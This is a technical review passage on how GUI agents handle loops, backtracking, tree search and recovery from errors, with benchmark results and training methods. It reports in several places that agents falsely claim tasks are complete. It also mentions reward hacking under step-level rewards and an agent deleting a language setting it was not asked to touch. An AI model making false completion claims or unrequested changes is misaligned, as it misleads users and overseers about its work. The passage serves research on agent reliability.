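Repetition is not always a mistake. Reading a long page can take several identical scrolls, and an agent that backs out of three wrong menus presses "back" three times. But the two WebArena figures may understate agents' tendency to repeat actions, because the software ended an attempt once the agent had repeated an action more than three times on the same page.

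Giving the small models more steps did not help. When Lee and Choi doubled the limit from 50 to 100, Qwen3-VL-30B went from 35.3% to 35.4%, Qwen3-VL-8B from 32.8% to 33.4%, and OpenCUA-7B from 27.2% to 26.1%. Fewer attempts ran out of steps, but more ended in a false claim of success.

Most agents also do far worse on OSWorld in attempts that contain a loop, according to *TIDE* (2026), with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the only exception. Loops may be partly a result of failure, though, since an agent is more likely to repeat itself on a task it cannot do.

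Successful attempts contain detours too. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 169 tasks in ten phone apps and compared each step with a transition graph of the app. In 51.2% of the successful attempts, the agent entered a loop or left the known routes to the goal at least once. Opening a wrong menu just to see what it contains counts as leaving the route. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest recovery score, which combines how often and how quickly an agent gets back on course. The score may understate how well strong models recover, because they probably go off course mainly in the harder places.

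### Weak fallback strategies in OS-MAP

*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 416 desktop tasks by how much the agent has to manage alone. At the second level, the user states a goal and conditions are predictable. At the third, the agent has to adapt when something unexpected happens or its plan stops working. UI-TARS-72B solved 14.0% of second-level tasks and 1.0% of third-level tasks, while people solved 74.8% and 65.2%. No agent solved more than 2.7% of the third-level tasks, about three of 115.

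The agents could close unexpected pop-ups and look through likely folders before acting, but they had trouble once they were off course. One failed to leave full-screen mode with a keyboard shortcut, so it could not reach the system controls. Another switched on theatre mode before resizing, which hid the controls it needed. The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date. Because the third level also includes disturbances, the low scores do not measure fallback strategies alone.

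### Searching a small menu tree

With depth-first search, an agent can try other routes without going in circles. When it reaches the end of a branch, it marks the branch as tried and returns to the nearest screen that still has an untried option.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to export all notes from a notes app. The Home screen offers Settings, Account and Tools. Settings contains Backup and General, and Account contains "Your data", which has the export button. The agent rates Settings as the most likely place and tries Backup first.

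| Action | Screen the agent then sees | Options marked as tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tap Settings | Settings | None |
| 2. Tap Backup | Backup, with no export button | None |
| 3. Go back | Settings | Backup |
| 4. Tap General | General, with no export button | Backup |
| 5. Go back | Settings | Backup, General |
| 6. Go back | Home | Backup, General, Settings |
| 7. Tap Account | Account | Backup, General, Settings |
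| 8. Tap "Your data" | Your data, with the export button | Backup, General, Settings |
| 9. Tap the export button | Export finished | Backup, General, Settings |

The search takes nine actions, compared with three on the direct route. This is exactly MobileBench-OL's limit of three times the minimum. If the agent did not record what it had tried, it could easily open Backup again at action 4 and exceed the limit.

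Even a systematic search needs good guesses. An app with three menu levels and five options at each has 155 pages to check (5 + 25 + 125), and entering and leaving each one would take 310 actions.

Best-first search saves actions by comparing all the untried options found so far, wherever they are. If the agent sees Backup and General and judges Account more promising than either, it can go straight back to Home and finish in five actions. But it may leave the right branch too early, as it would if the export button were under Backup, one tap away from where the agent turned back.

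### Checking each action with BacktrackAgent

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *BacktrackAgent* (not the MobileBench-OL team), built a phone agent that checks every action immediately and can take one step back:

1. A generator proposes an action, and the system carries it out.
2. The verifier applies fixed rules. It rejects an action that has an invalid format or leaves the page unchanged.
3. The judger, a trained model, compares the pages before and after the action and decides whether it helped with the task.
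4. If either of them rejects the action, the agent returns to the previous page. The reflector then proposes a replacement, using the list of actions already tried there.
5. The checks repeat until both modules accept an action or the agent reaches the maximum number of attempts.

On the phone dataset Mobile3M, the agent completed 54.1% of tasks, compared with 48.5% without the three modules. Almost all of that gain comes from the judger, since success was 48.8% without it. Wu and colleagues emphasise a larger gain of 7.6 points, but that is over a different agent, ReachAgent.

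The judger and reflector needed the page that an action led to as input. When Wu and colleagues instead gave them the page from before the action, with the chosen control marked, the gain fell from 5.7 points to 0.7. An agent that only reconsiders its choice before acting may therefore improve very little.

The modules still missed most mistakes. Out of every 1,000 actions, about 195 were wrong. The agent flagged 85 of these and corrected 24. It also flagged 28 correct actions and replaced 8 of them with wrong ones, so the net gain was about 16 correct actions per 1,000. This gain accumulates over a task of several steps, but each step took almost twice as long (1.9 seconds instead of 1.0). Going back was easier than in a live app, because Mobile3M stores the pages and the links between them.

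### Going back several levels with BEAP-Agent

In the notes app, BacktrackAgent could accept Settings as a sensible first choice and later reject Backup and General, but it would have no way to reconsider Settings itself. *BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents an agent that uses depth-first search and can go back more than one level.

BEAP-Agent has three parts. A Planner divides the task into subtasks, and an Executor performs the clicks and typing. After each action, a Tracker updates the plan and decides whether to continue, go back, give up or finish. To go back, the Executor works out the necessary actions from the recorded history, and the Tracker checks whether they worked. The agent then records the failed path, and the Planner writes a new plan that avoids it.

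In the formal description, the agent leaves a screen after trying every possible action there. Real screens have too many actions for that, so in practice the agent relies on the Tracker to judge when it has reached a dead end.

BEAP-Agent scored 28.2% on OSWorld, compared with 24.0% for UI-TARS-1.5 alone. Lu and colleagues describe this 4.2-point gain as a 17.5% improvement, which is a relative figure. BEAP-Agent also used GPT-4o as its Planner and Tracker, so a fairer baseline is the same system with backtracking switched off, which scored 26.3%. Backtracking therefore added 1.9 points, or seven tasks.

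That is a small gain for an agent that went back in 35.8% of tasks, or about 132. BEAP-Agent reached a valid earlier state in 65.5% of its tries. Without the Tracker, the score fell to 23.6%, so keeping the plan up to date may have mattered more than being able to go back. The 28.2% score dates from early 2026 and was achieved with older models. It is far below the scores of current agents, the best of which had reached 90.2% on the verified version of OSWorld by August.

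### Tree search on websites

Search methods for web agents explore several branches before they commit to one. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, showed that this works on realistic copies of websites. Their best-first search runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o answers the question "what next?" 20 times, and the software keeps up to five of the most frequent actions.
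2. The software adds the pages that these actions lead to to a queue. Each new page starts with the score of the page before it.
3. The agent opens the page with the highest score in the queue.
4. GPT-4o judges the page 20 times. Each judgement counts as 1 if the task looks complete, 0.5 if the agent seems to be on the way, and 0 otherwise. The average becomes the page's score.
5. The search continues until a page scores high enough or the agent has examined 20 pages. The agent then goes to the best page it found.

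If four judgements are that the task is complete, ten that the agent is on the way and six that it is failing, the page scores (4 + 5 + 0)/20, or 0.45.

On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% with a limit of five committed actions. Without search, an agent allowed 30 actions scored 19.8%, so trying alternatives evidently helped much more than carrying on for longer. However, the five-action limit excludes actions taken during the search, which can require up to 20 times as many calls to the model.

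Koh and colleagues also varied the size of the search on 200 of the tasks, always with up to 20 pages per search.

| Steps the search looks ahead | Actions considered per page | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 24.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 26.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 32.0% |
| 2 | 5 | 35.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 35.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 37.0% |

More than half of the gain comes from looking a single step ahead. This fits the BacktrackAgent result, in which seeing the next page made most of the difference. Deeper search adds less, perhaps because the scores are unreliable. Success fell from 37.0% to 28.5% when each page was judged once instead of 20 times, and rose to 43.5% with a perfect judge. Even with perfect scoring, the agent would still have failed more than half of the tasks.

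Later systems try to reduce wasted search. *Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into subtasks and scores pages by their progress on the current one. The agent also records the actions it has tried on each page and shares this record between branches. While it works on one branch, it can follow ordinary links from others in the background. He, Cui and colleagues report that this method cuts running time by up to 40.4% compared with earlier methods.

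WebOperator, the agent built by Dihan and colleagues, scores actions before carrying them out. It prefers reversible actions and postpones those that may change stored data. It also merges proposed actions that would have the same effect, so it doesn't use up its budget on small variants of one idea.

| | Tree search, 2024 | Branch-and-Browse, 2025 | WebOperator, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Pages, by how close they seem to the goal | Pages, by progress on the current subtask | Proposed actions, by expected benefit and safety |
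| How it returns to a page | Resets the site and repeats every action | Loads the nearest saved address and repeats the rest | Does the same, but tests the route in a second tab first |
| Search limit | 20 pages per committed action | 10 steps per subtask | 20 steps for the whole task |
| WebArena score with GPT-4o | 19.2% | 35.8% | 54.6% |

Much of WebOperator's lead seems to come from a better basic agent, though Dihan and colleagues, who ran the tests that suggest this, attribute the lead to the search design. Without search, the agent solved 47.7% of a subset of 155 WebArena tasks, and 53.5% once the software filtered out invalid actions. The full search system solved 60.0%, ten more tasks than the filtered agent, but generated 3.6 times as many actions.

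Adding a plain tree search to an agent that already compared several actions lowered its score from 54.8% to 51.6%. The difference is only five tasks and may be due to chance, but there is no sign here that search helps by itself. The score rose to 58.7% after Dihan and colleagues added better rules for choosing the next branch.

WebOperator's score also rises with its search limit, from 24.4% with 5 steps to 42.7% with 10 and 54.6% with 20. Part of this increase comes from having enough steps to finish the task, since a five-step limit rules out any task that needs six. The agent went back at least once in about 40% of successful attempts, and five or more times in fewer than 3%.

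### Checking completion, breaking loops and finding a tutorial

Han and colleagues' VLAA-GUI agent continues along one route instead of keeping a tree of alternatives. Three additional parts step in when it tries to stop, gets stuck or lacks knowledge.

The completion check begins by turning the task into a list of results that should be visible on the screen. When the agent judges that all of them are present, a separate model call compares the original request with the screen and recent actions. The agent can finish only if this second check passes. Otherwise, it receives an explanation of what is missing.

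The loop breaker has three levels. If the same action produces no visible change twice, the agent has to use a different kind of action, such as a keyboard shortcut instead of a click. If the same screen appears three times without progress, the agent has to change its strategy. A model also reviews the recent steps for less obvious loops and can ban the action the agent keeps repeating.

The third part is a search tool. When the agent does not know how to do something, it can ask a "how to" question, and a model with web access returns a short text tutorial.

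In one OSWorld task, the agent had to make the slide numbers in a presentation red. It changed one master slide, a template that controls other slides, and declared the task complete. The completion check rejected this because the number was still grey. The agent then looked up a tutorial, learned that a presentation can have several master slides, and found the second one. The check rejected its next claim too, because the agent had not saved the file. It then saved the file and finished correctly.

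The system scored 77.5% on OSWorld with Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives results for two other models when Han and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time. The last column gives results from WindowsAgentArena, the Windows benchmark also used for ReTrace.

| Version | Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | Gemini 3 Flash, Windows, 50 steps |
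|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63.1% | 68.8% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 60.4% |
| No completion check | 66.0% | 67.3% | 68.5% | 68.8% | 51.3% |
| No loop breaker | 58.9% | 67.0% | 69.7% | 71.6% | 52.6% |
| No tutorial search | 62.5% | 65.8% | 68.9% | 70.0% | 49.4% |

The Windows results are the clearest, where removing each part reduced the number of completed tasks by 12 to 17 out of 154. Most differences on OSWorld are small enough to be partly noise, since 2 percentage points is about seven tasks. The loop breaker made almost no difference for Sonnet 4.6 with 100 steps, probably because that model seldom gets stuck. The completion check seems to have harmed Gemini 3 Flash with 50 steps, possibly because checking and corrections used up steps the agent needed for the task.

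False claims of success remained the most common type of failure. For Sonnet 4.6, the completion check reduced them from 105 to 91, but 91.9% of its failed attempts still ended with a false claim. The same model did the work and judged the result, so it may have repeated its mistakes when judging.

### When written warnings do not work

Smaller models often cannot use this kind of advice. Lee and Choi gave Qwen3-VL-30B written warnings modelled on VLAA-GUI's. The model repeated exactly the same action after 61.5% of warnings that it was in a loop, and it claimed success again after 73.4% of messages rejecting that claim. In one case, the model kept failing to turn on a switch, and its written reflection only restated the instruction to turn it on.

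Yet the model could often produce a better action when sampled several times. In one attempt, it kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty, but another sampled action from the same screen was to type the web address directly. When the model was repeating itself, four samples gave four different actions in 47.7% of cases and the same action every time in 8.4%.

Lee and Choi's method, CANDID, uses these alternatives. When a simple rule flags a loop and the model confirms it, the software samples four actions, removes those that would continue the loop, and lets the model choose from the rest. When the agent tries to stop, the software samples four more actions and lets it stop only if all four also mark the task as complete.

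Suppose an agent has not finished its task but reports that it has in half of its samples. Four independent samples would all contain this false report only 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If the task is complete and the agent reports this in 95% of its samples, all four would agree 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Requiring all four to agree would therefore block most false reports but sometimes cause unnecessary extra steps.

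Real samples are less independent. Samples from Qwen3-VL-8B were unanimous 88.2% of the time, so Lee and Choi had little disagreement to use and applied only the loop control to that model. CANDID raised success rates by 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points across the three models and two step limits. The gains are probably real, since each figure is an average of five runs, but the agents still failed about 60% or more of the tasks.

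### Deciding that a function is missing

An agent can also give up too soon. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an app has a certain function, and that the function, if it exists, is equally likely to be in any of five menus. If the agent searches four of them thoroughly and finds nothing, there is still a 64% chance that the function is in the fifth.

The same figure applies if the agent opens all five menus but would overlook the function 20% of the time. The chance that the function exists and the agent missed it is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, compared with a 10% chance that it was never there, so a second, more careful look would be worthwhile. Similarly, in VLAA-GUI, an agent that keeps returning to the same screen must change its strategy, but it needs separate evidence before it can declare a task impossible.

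### Routes around the interface

When an agent has tried the wrong menu, its best alternative is sometimes to bypass the menus. It can type the web address of a settings page, edit a configuration file or write a short program that renames a hundred files. If it already knows the address or command, it doesn't have to search the interface for the function.

Switching between writing code and using the screen can save many steps. Bai and colleagues cite CoAct-1, an agent that does this and averaged 10.15 steps per task, compared with 14.90 for UI-TARS and 15.22 for GTA-1, both screen-based agents. VLAA-GUI's loop breaker also suggests using the command line or editing files directly when clicking fails.

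Such routes are not always available, especially on phones, and some desktop functions exist only as buttons. A direct address helps only if the agent knows it or can guess it. Even if the agent could change an option with a command, it may need to see the interface first to learn which options exist.

A score that includes these routes is weak evidence of whether an agent can navigate menus. Most OSWorld checkers examine the final result, so an agent passes whether it found the right setting on the screen or changed the file behind it. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, 50 of them through a terminal. It then succeeded through the interface on 30 of the remaining 50, or 60%. It might have done even worse using the interface for the 50 terminal tasks, since an agent may choose the terminal when the menus are difficult.

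Chen and colleagues noticed this preference in OS-MAP, where commercial models often tried commands or direct addresses when the task called for ordinary navigation. In VLAA-GUI, part of the loop breaker's benefit may come from sending the agent to the command line, and the tests do not separate this effect from that of finding a better route through the menus.

Researchers can avoid the problem by limiting the available actions. Zhang and colleagues allowed only taps, swipes, typing, Enter, "back" and waiting, and kept every task within one app. Lu and colleagues restricted BEAP-Agent to the mouse and keyboard. This is less strict, because a desktop agent can still open a terminal with the keyboard. Running the same tasks with and without commands would show how much of an agent's score depends on them.

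## Training agents to recover from their own errors

Developers usually teach GUI agents by imitation. They record successful attempts, show the model each screen and the steps that led to it, and adjust the model to make the recorded action more likely. This method, supervised fine-tuning, covers only the screens that a competent user reaches, so an agent that makes a mistake lands on a screen it has no example for. An agent with a 5% chance of error at each step will make at least one mistake in 64% of 20-step tasks (1 − 0.95²⁰).

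Training on interfaces can also weaken an ability the model already had. In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed models two consecutive screenshots and asked whether the action between them had achieved a stated purpose. In a separate multiple-choice test, models had to pick the action that would undo an earlier one.

| Model | Correct when the action had failed | Correct when the action had worked | Correct on undoing |
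|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, a general model | 51.1% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| After ordinary interface training | 21.6% | 94.4% | 40.7% |
| After interface training with examples of these tasks | 93.5% | 81.6% | 93.8% |

Ordinary interface training, which covers skills such as finding controls and reading text, made the model much more likely to say that an action had worked, whether or not it had. Adding examples of the two tasks to the training brought this small model close to Gemini 2.5 Pro on both.

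### Inserted errors with immediate corrections

Wu and colleagues (not the MobileBench-OL team) then turned recordings of successful attempts into examples of recovery. In one method, a language model rewrote the goal so that a recorded action became a plausible mistake. For example, opening Google Calendar becomes a mistake if the new goal names a different calendar app. The model then wrote the next step, in which the agent recognises the mistake and either corrects it directly or presses "back" and tries something else. The other method kept the goal and inserted an action that changes nothing, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page.

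The correction always comes in the next step, so the agent never practises finding a mistake it made ten steps earlier. The mistakes are those that another model rates as plausible, which may differ from those the agent would make. The method also assumes that "back" restores the previous screen exactly, which is not always true.

A later training stage does use the agent's own mistakes. The agent attempts tasks in Android apps, and a language model finds the first wrong action in each failed attempt. The model then writes one example of the right action on that screen and another of how to correct the mistake on the next screen.

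On the harder tasks in this environment, an agent that learned only from successful behaviour scored 14.6%. Adding the inserted errors raised this to 23.6%, and correcting the agent's own mistakes raised it to 34.7%. Some of the new examples teach the agent to avoid the mistake, so the last gain does not come from recovery alone. The final model also scored 34.5% on AndroidWorld, a separate phone benchmark. The benefit outside the training apps is unclear, however, because there is no score for the same model trained without reflection data.

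Reflection training also helped the model learn from failed clicks. On the grounding benchmark ScreenSpot, the version with ordinary interface training hit the target within three tries in 84.8% of cases when it received feedback on its misses and in 87.2% when the tries were independent, so the feedback did not help. After reflection training, the success rates were 89.6% with feedback and 87.4% with independent tries.

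Random exploration also produces recordings with wrong turns, but these recordings do not necessarily show how to recover. In *GUI-ReWalk*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) let an agent tap at random until a language model inferred a goal from the current screen. If the agent then got stuck, the model replaced the goal with one reachable from there. This keeps the recording going, but a user whose agent gets stuck usually still wants the original task done.

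### RoTS: growing a tree of attempts

Bu and colleagues, who built the takeover test GUI-RobustEval, also developed a way to collect recoveries from mistakes that agents really make. Their method, Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis (RoTS), arranges many attempts at one task in a tree, where each node is a screen and each branch is a different action:

1. An agent attempts the task four times from the start.
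2. A language-model judge decides which attempts succeeded. It agreed with human experts on 90% of 500 attempts.
3. In the successful part of the tree, the software picks a screen where the agent is likely to err. It resets the computer, replays the actions up to that screen and lets the agent continue from there.
4. In the failed part, a model called the reflector compares each failed attempt with neighbouring branches. It proposes where the error happened and writes advice on repairing it.
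5. The software replays the attempt up to the erroneous state, and a recovery agent continues with the advice.
6. The software repeats steps 2 to 5 for 32 rounds, which gives 68 attempts per task.
7. Other models check each step and keep those that made sense and had the intended effect, including good steps from failed attempts.

To pick a screen in step 3, the software calculates a fragility score for each candidate:

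fᵢ = (1 − rᵢ) + c √(ln(Vₚ + 1) / (Vᵢ + 1))

Here rᵢ is the share of sampled next actions on screen i that a critic model judges correct, so 1 − rᵢ estimates how likely the agent is to err there. Vᵢ is the number of times the software has branched from this screen, and Vₚ is the same count for the screen before it in the tree. The constant c, which Bu and colleagues set to 0.25, determines how strongly the score favours screens the software has rarely branched from.

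Suppose two screens follow the same parent screen. Screen A is a crowded menu where the agent often makes mistakes, and screen B is a simple dialog box.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions among four samples | 2 | 3 |
| Estimated chance of an error, 1 − rᵢ | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Earlier branches from this screen, Vᵢ | 15 | 0 |
| Earlier branches from the parent, Vₚ | 8 | 8 |
| Bonus for neglected screens | 0.25 × √(2.197/16) = 0.09 | 0.25 × √(2.197/1) = 0.37 |
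| Fragility score, fᵢ | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The software branches from B because it has already explored A fifteen times, even though the agent errs more often on A. If it had not yet branched from either screen, it would have chosen A, which would have scored 0.87 to B's 0.62. The bonus is zero when the software has never branched from the parent, because ln 1 is zero, so the score then depends only on the estimated chance of an error. For failed branches, the software uses the same formula but replaces 1 − rᵢ with a priority from the reflector.

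In one tree, an agent finished changing a computer's language settings but then removed English from the list without being asked. Two steps later, the reflector advised restoring English, and the recovery agent did so and completed the task. In another branch, an agent kept scrolling through a long list of languages, and the reflector advised typing "Japanese" into the search bar.

The training examples include the earlier mistakes as history, so the model practises responding to them, but it learns to reproduce only the thought and action of the step that passed the checks.

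Bu and colleagues ran RoTS on 20,000 tasks with three agents, at a cost of about $48,100. They trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on 800,000 of the resulting steps, a tenth of which were reflections on an error. The larger model, RoTS-32B, solved 47.4% of OSWorld tasks within 50 steps, compared with 34.1% for the similarly sized OpenCUA-32B. It was also more consistent, solving 33.8% of tasks in all four of its attempts (All-Pass@4), compared with 15.5% for OpenCUA-32B. Leading agents now score far higher on OSWorld, so these results are useful mainly for comparing training methods.

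At depth 5 on GUI-RobustEval, RoTS-32B completed 33.2% of tasks, almost the same as Qwen3-VL-Plus at 33.5%. Qwen3-VL-Plus served as the recovery agent and rewrote the thoughts in the training data, so part of the gain may come from copying a stronger model. It also judged error awareness, and the human check of its verdicts did not include the RoTS models.

### Which data made the difference

To compare kinds of data, Bu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model several times on 100,000 steps. AgentNet, a dataset of human demonstrations, supplied ordinary steps and reflections on people's mistakes.

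| Training data | Error awareness | Success after takeover | OSWorld | OSWorld, All-Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human steps only | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| 90% ordinary human steps, 10% reflections on human errors | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| 90% ordinary human steps, 10% reflections on agents' errors | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| 90% ordinary agent steps, 10% reflections on agents' errors | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% | 14.1% |

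Reflections on human errors added less than a percentage point on OSWorld, or about three tasks. Reflections on agents' errors added 3.5 points, or about 13 tasks, although they made up only a tenth of the data. Bu and colleagues conclude that these reflections match the mistakes agents actually make. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in how long the errors last and which models wrote the thoughts. The agents' errors came from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OpenCUA-7B and Qwen3-VL-Plus, so they are not strictly the trained model's own.

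Too much reflection data can lower an agent's performance. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 18.5% of OSWorld tasks without any reflection data, 21.4% when reflections made up 10% of the data, and 14.8% when they made up 30%.

Both ways of growing the tree helped. When trained on data from ordinary repeated attempts, the model completed 12.1% of takeover tasks. Branching from fragile screens raised this to 14.4%, generating recoveries to 18.1%, and using both to 22.1%. The advice itself seems to matter less, since in a separate test Qwen3-VL-Plus recovered in 44.3% of attempts without advice and 46.1% with it.

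Most of the benefit came from fairly short recoveries. When recoveries in the training data were limited to five steps, the model completed 20.7% of takeover tasks, compared with 22.1% with no limit. However, the takeover test goes only five steps past the error, so it could easily understate the value of longer examples.

### ReRail: verified recoveries from long failures

Hu and colleagues collected much longer recoveries with ReRail, the method they used to build CUA-Recovery. Their workflows include the correct value at every step, so comparing a failed attempt with these values shows where it went wrong, and nobody has to insert an error. ReRail cuts the failed attempt at several points up to 25 steps after the mistake, and the base model, Qwen3.5-35B, has to finish the task from there.

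The model seldom manages this alone, so ReRail gives it increasingly specific hints. The hints below are invented examples for the earlier case in which an agent counted nine trophy categories instead of ten.

| Hint | What it contains | Imagined example | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The step that was wrong | "You made an error when you counted the categories." | Up to 8 |
| Level 2 | Also the evidence that conflicts with it | "The document lists ten categories." | Up to 8 |
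| Level 3 | Also the affected data | "The quantity in the order is wrong." | Up to 8, then one by a teacher model |

ReRail keeps the first continuation that completes the task according to an automatic verifier, and produces no training example if none does. It then removes the hints from the training input and checks the model's reasoning for information that could only have come from them. Otherwise the model might learn to follow hints that no user would give it.

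The resulting 8,577 examples average 60 steps, and about two thirds span several apps. Hu and colleagues trained the base model on these examples and, as a control, separately on an equal amount of text from successful attempts at the same workflows. The recovery tests use different workflows from the training set, but both sets derive from tasks in MyPCBench. Odysseys uses tasks on live websites, which are outside the training environment.

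| Training data | Error awareness | Share of task requirements met after takeover | MyPCBench, clean start | Odysseys, clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful attempts | 23.6% | 10.7% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

The clean-start columns give Pass@3. Recovery examples helped much more than successful attempts on every measure, even when the agent started without an inherited error. An agent starting from scratch also makes mistakes, so better recovery should help it too. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because successful attempts probably come more often from easier workflows and because the teacher model wrote some of the recoveries.

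Complete recovery remained rare. On the base model's own failures, the trained model finished 4.7% of tasks at depth 0 and 1.8% at depth 15. It finished none at depth 20 or 25, though it still detected about 30% of the errors at those depths.

The trained model completed 15.2% of tasks when it took over from Kimi-K3 at depth 20, so distance from the mistake is not the only obstacle. A strong agent like Kimi-K3 has probably done more of the other work correctly by the time of a takeover. On Kimi-K3's failures, the trained model did better than Kimi-K3 itself at depths 0 to 10 (16.6% against 11.6% at depth 0), but Kimi-K3 did better at depth 20, completing 23.1%.

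### Recovery through reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself, and training makes the actions from its better attempts more likely. It therefore reaches the screens that its own mistakes produce, without anyone having to record them. Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts in a group:

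Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages its actions. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, its Aᵢ is +1.73 and each failure's is −0.58. If all four fail, their rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from them. Agents therefore learn little from hard tasks when the only reward comes at the end. Rewarding intermediate steps gives more feedback, but *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that it can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent earns the reward without doing the task.

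The most direct measurement of recovery comes from outside GUI work. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after GRPO training. They used programming tasks and FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. Both versions faced the same situations, some just after the researchers had inserted a wrong action.

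| | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations in which the trained version acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Situations after an error in which it acted better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Task success after an error, before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Task success after an error, after training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Training improved how the model responded to errors, but not its average decision. During training on the programming tasks, the reward for whole attempts rose while the average quality of single steps fell slightly. An agent rewarded only at the end has little reason to avoid mistakes it can fix later. Tolerating such mistakes would be dangerous when an agent makes payments or deletes data, and Zhu and colleagues raise a similar concern about irreversible actions.

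The advantage also shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when the model had only a few turns. A GUI agent trained this way might look no better on a benchmark with a tight step limit. Zhu and colleagues report more even results when they varied the number of turns during training. The errors they inserted were only one step old, so the study provides little evidence about errors that stay hidden.

*ReTerm* (2026) trains agents that type commands in a terminal in two stages. The agent first imitates examples of recovery from its own errors, then practises original tasks and recovery tasks together through reinforcement learning. Rewards rose on both kinds of task, with larger gains on the recovery tasks.

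### Learning to explore

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) tests whether reinforcement learning improves navigation. It generates artificial apps with up to seven levels of screens, unusual icons and random names, so a model cannot rely on knowledge of real apps. The agent must get from one screen to a target screen and can always tap "home" or "back". The paper compares imitation with two kinds of reinforcement learning. One rewards single actions in recorded attempts, and the other rewards a whole attempt only if it reaches the target.

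| Training | Success on one attempt | Success in at least one of five | Two-step routes, one of five | Seven-step routes, one of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 14.3% | 20.9% | 74.2% | 1.3% |
| Rewards for single actions | 17.2% | 22.3% | 70.1% | 3.4% |
| Rewards for whole attempts | 17.5% | 25.2% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

Rewarding whole attempts hardly changed the agent's results when it had one attempt but improved them more when it had five, which suggests that it tried more varied routes. The agent did better on long routes and worse on short ones. In one example, it took a wrong turn on its fourth click, backed out several times and eventually reached the target.

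This is weaker evidence about unfamiliar software than it appears, because the imitation data included the individual links between screens in the test area, so the agent only had to combine links it had already seen into new routes. When the icons or names changed, all three versions completed only about 6% to 8% of longer routes in offline tests. After further training on real interfaces, the whole-attempt version scored 15.5% on AndroidWorld and the single-action version 14.7%, a difference of one task.

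The paper also found that too much imitation beforehand limits what reinforcement learning can add. Among models trained on the recordings for one to five passes, the one trained for a single pass reached the highest reward in later training on single actions, probably because its behavior was less fixed and it still tried different actions.

*ScreenExplorer* (Niu, Ji et al., 2025) rewarded an agent for exploring a Linux desktop without a task. A second model predicted the screen that would follow each action. The agent received a larger reward when the real screen differed from the prediction, and also when the screen changed a lot. Training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average diversity score, which measures how much the visited screens differed from one another, from 0.21 to 0.51. The 72-billion-parameter version without this training scored 0.43 under the same settings.

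Part of that gain came from better command formatting and had little to do with curiosity. Only 62% of the small model's commands had the correct format before training, compared with 99% afterwards, and an invalid command does not open anything. The agent also fell into exploration traps, such as repeatedly opening the first news item or going to video sites, where there is always something new. Niu and colleagues did not test whether the agent became better at completing tasks, so greater diversity may not mean more useful exploration.

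### The cost of reflecting too much

Training an agent to look for mistakes can make it see mistakes that are not there, which Bu and colleagues call over-reflection. The RoTS model described earlier went back from a half-loaded shopping page twice and gave almost the same reasons both times. Over-reflection wastes steps and may also explain why a 30% share of reflection data lowered the OSWorld score.

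In the screenshot test by Wu and colleagues, the model wrongly rejected 18.4% of successful actions after reflection training, up from 5.6% after ordinary interface training. Half of the actions in the test had failed, but a capable agent fails much less often. If 10 of 100 actions fail, the model would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 17 of the 90 successful ones, so nearly two thirds of its alarms would be false.

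ReRail carries a similar risk. All its training examples begin with an error, so the model could learn to suspect earlier work even when that work is correct. Awareness rates do not count such false alarms, but the higher clean-start scores are some evidence against this problem, because an agent that kept abandoning correct work would be unlikely to complete more tasks.
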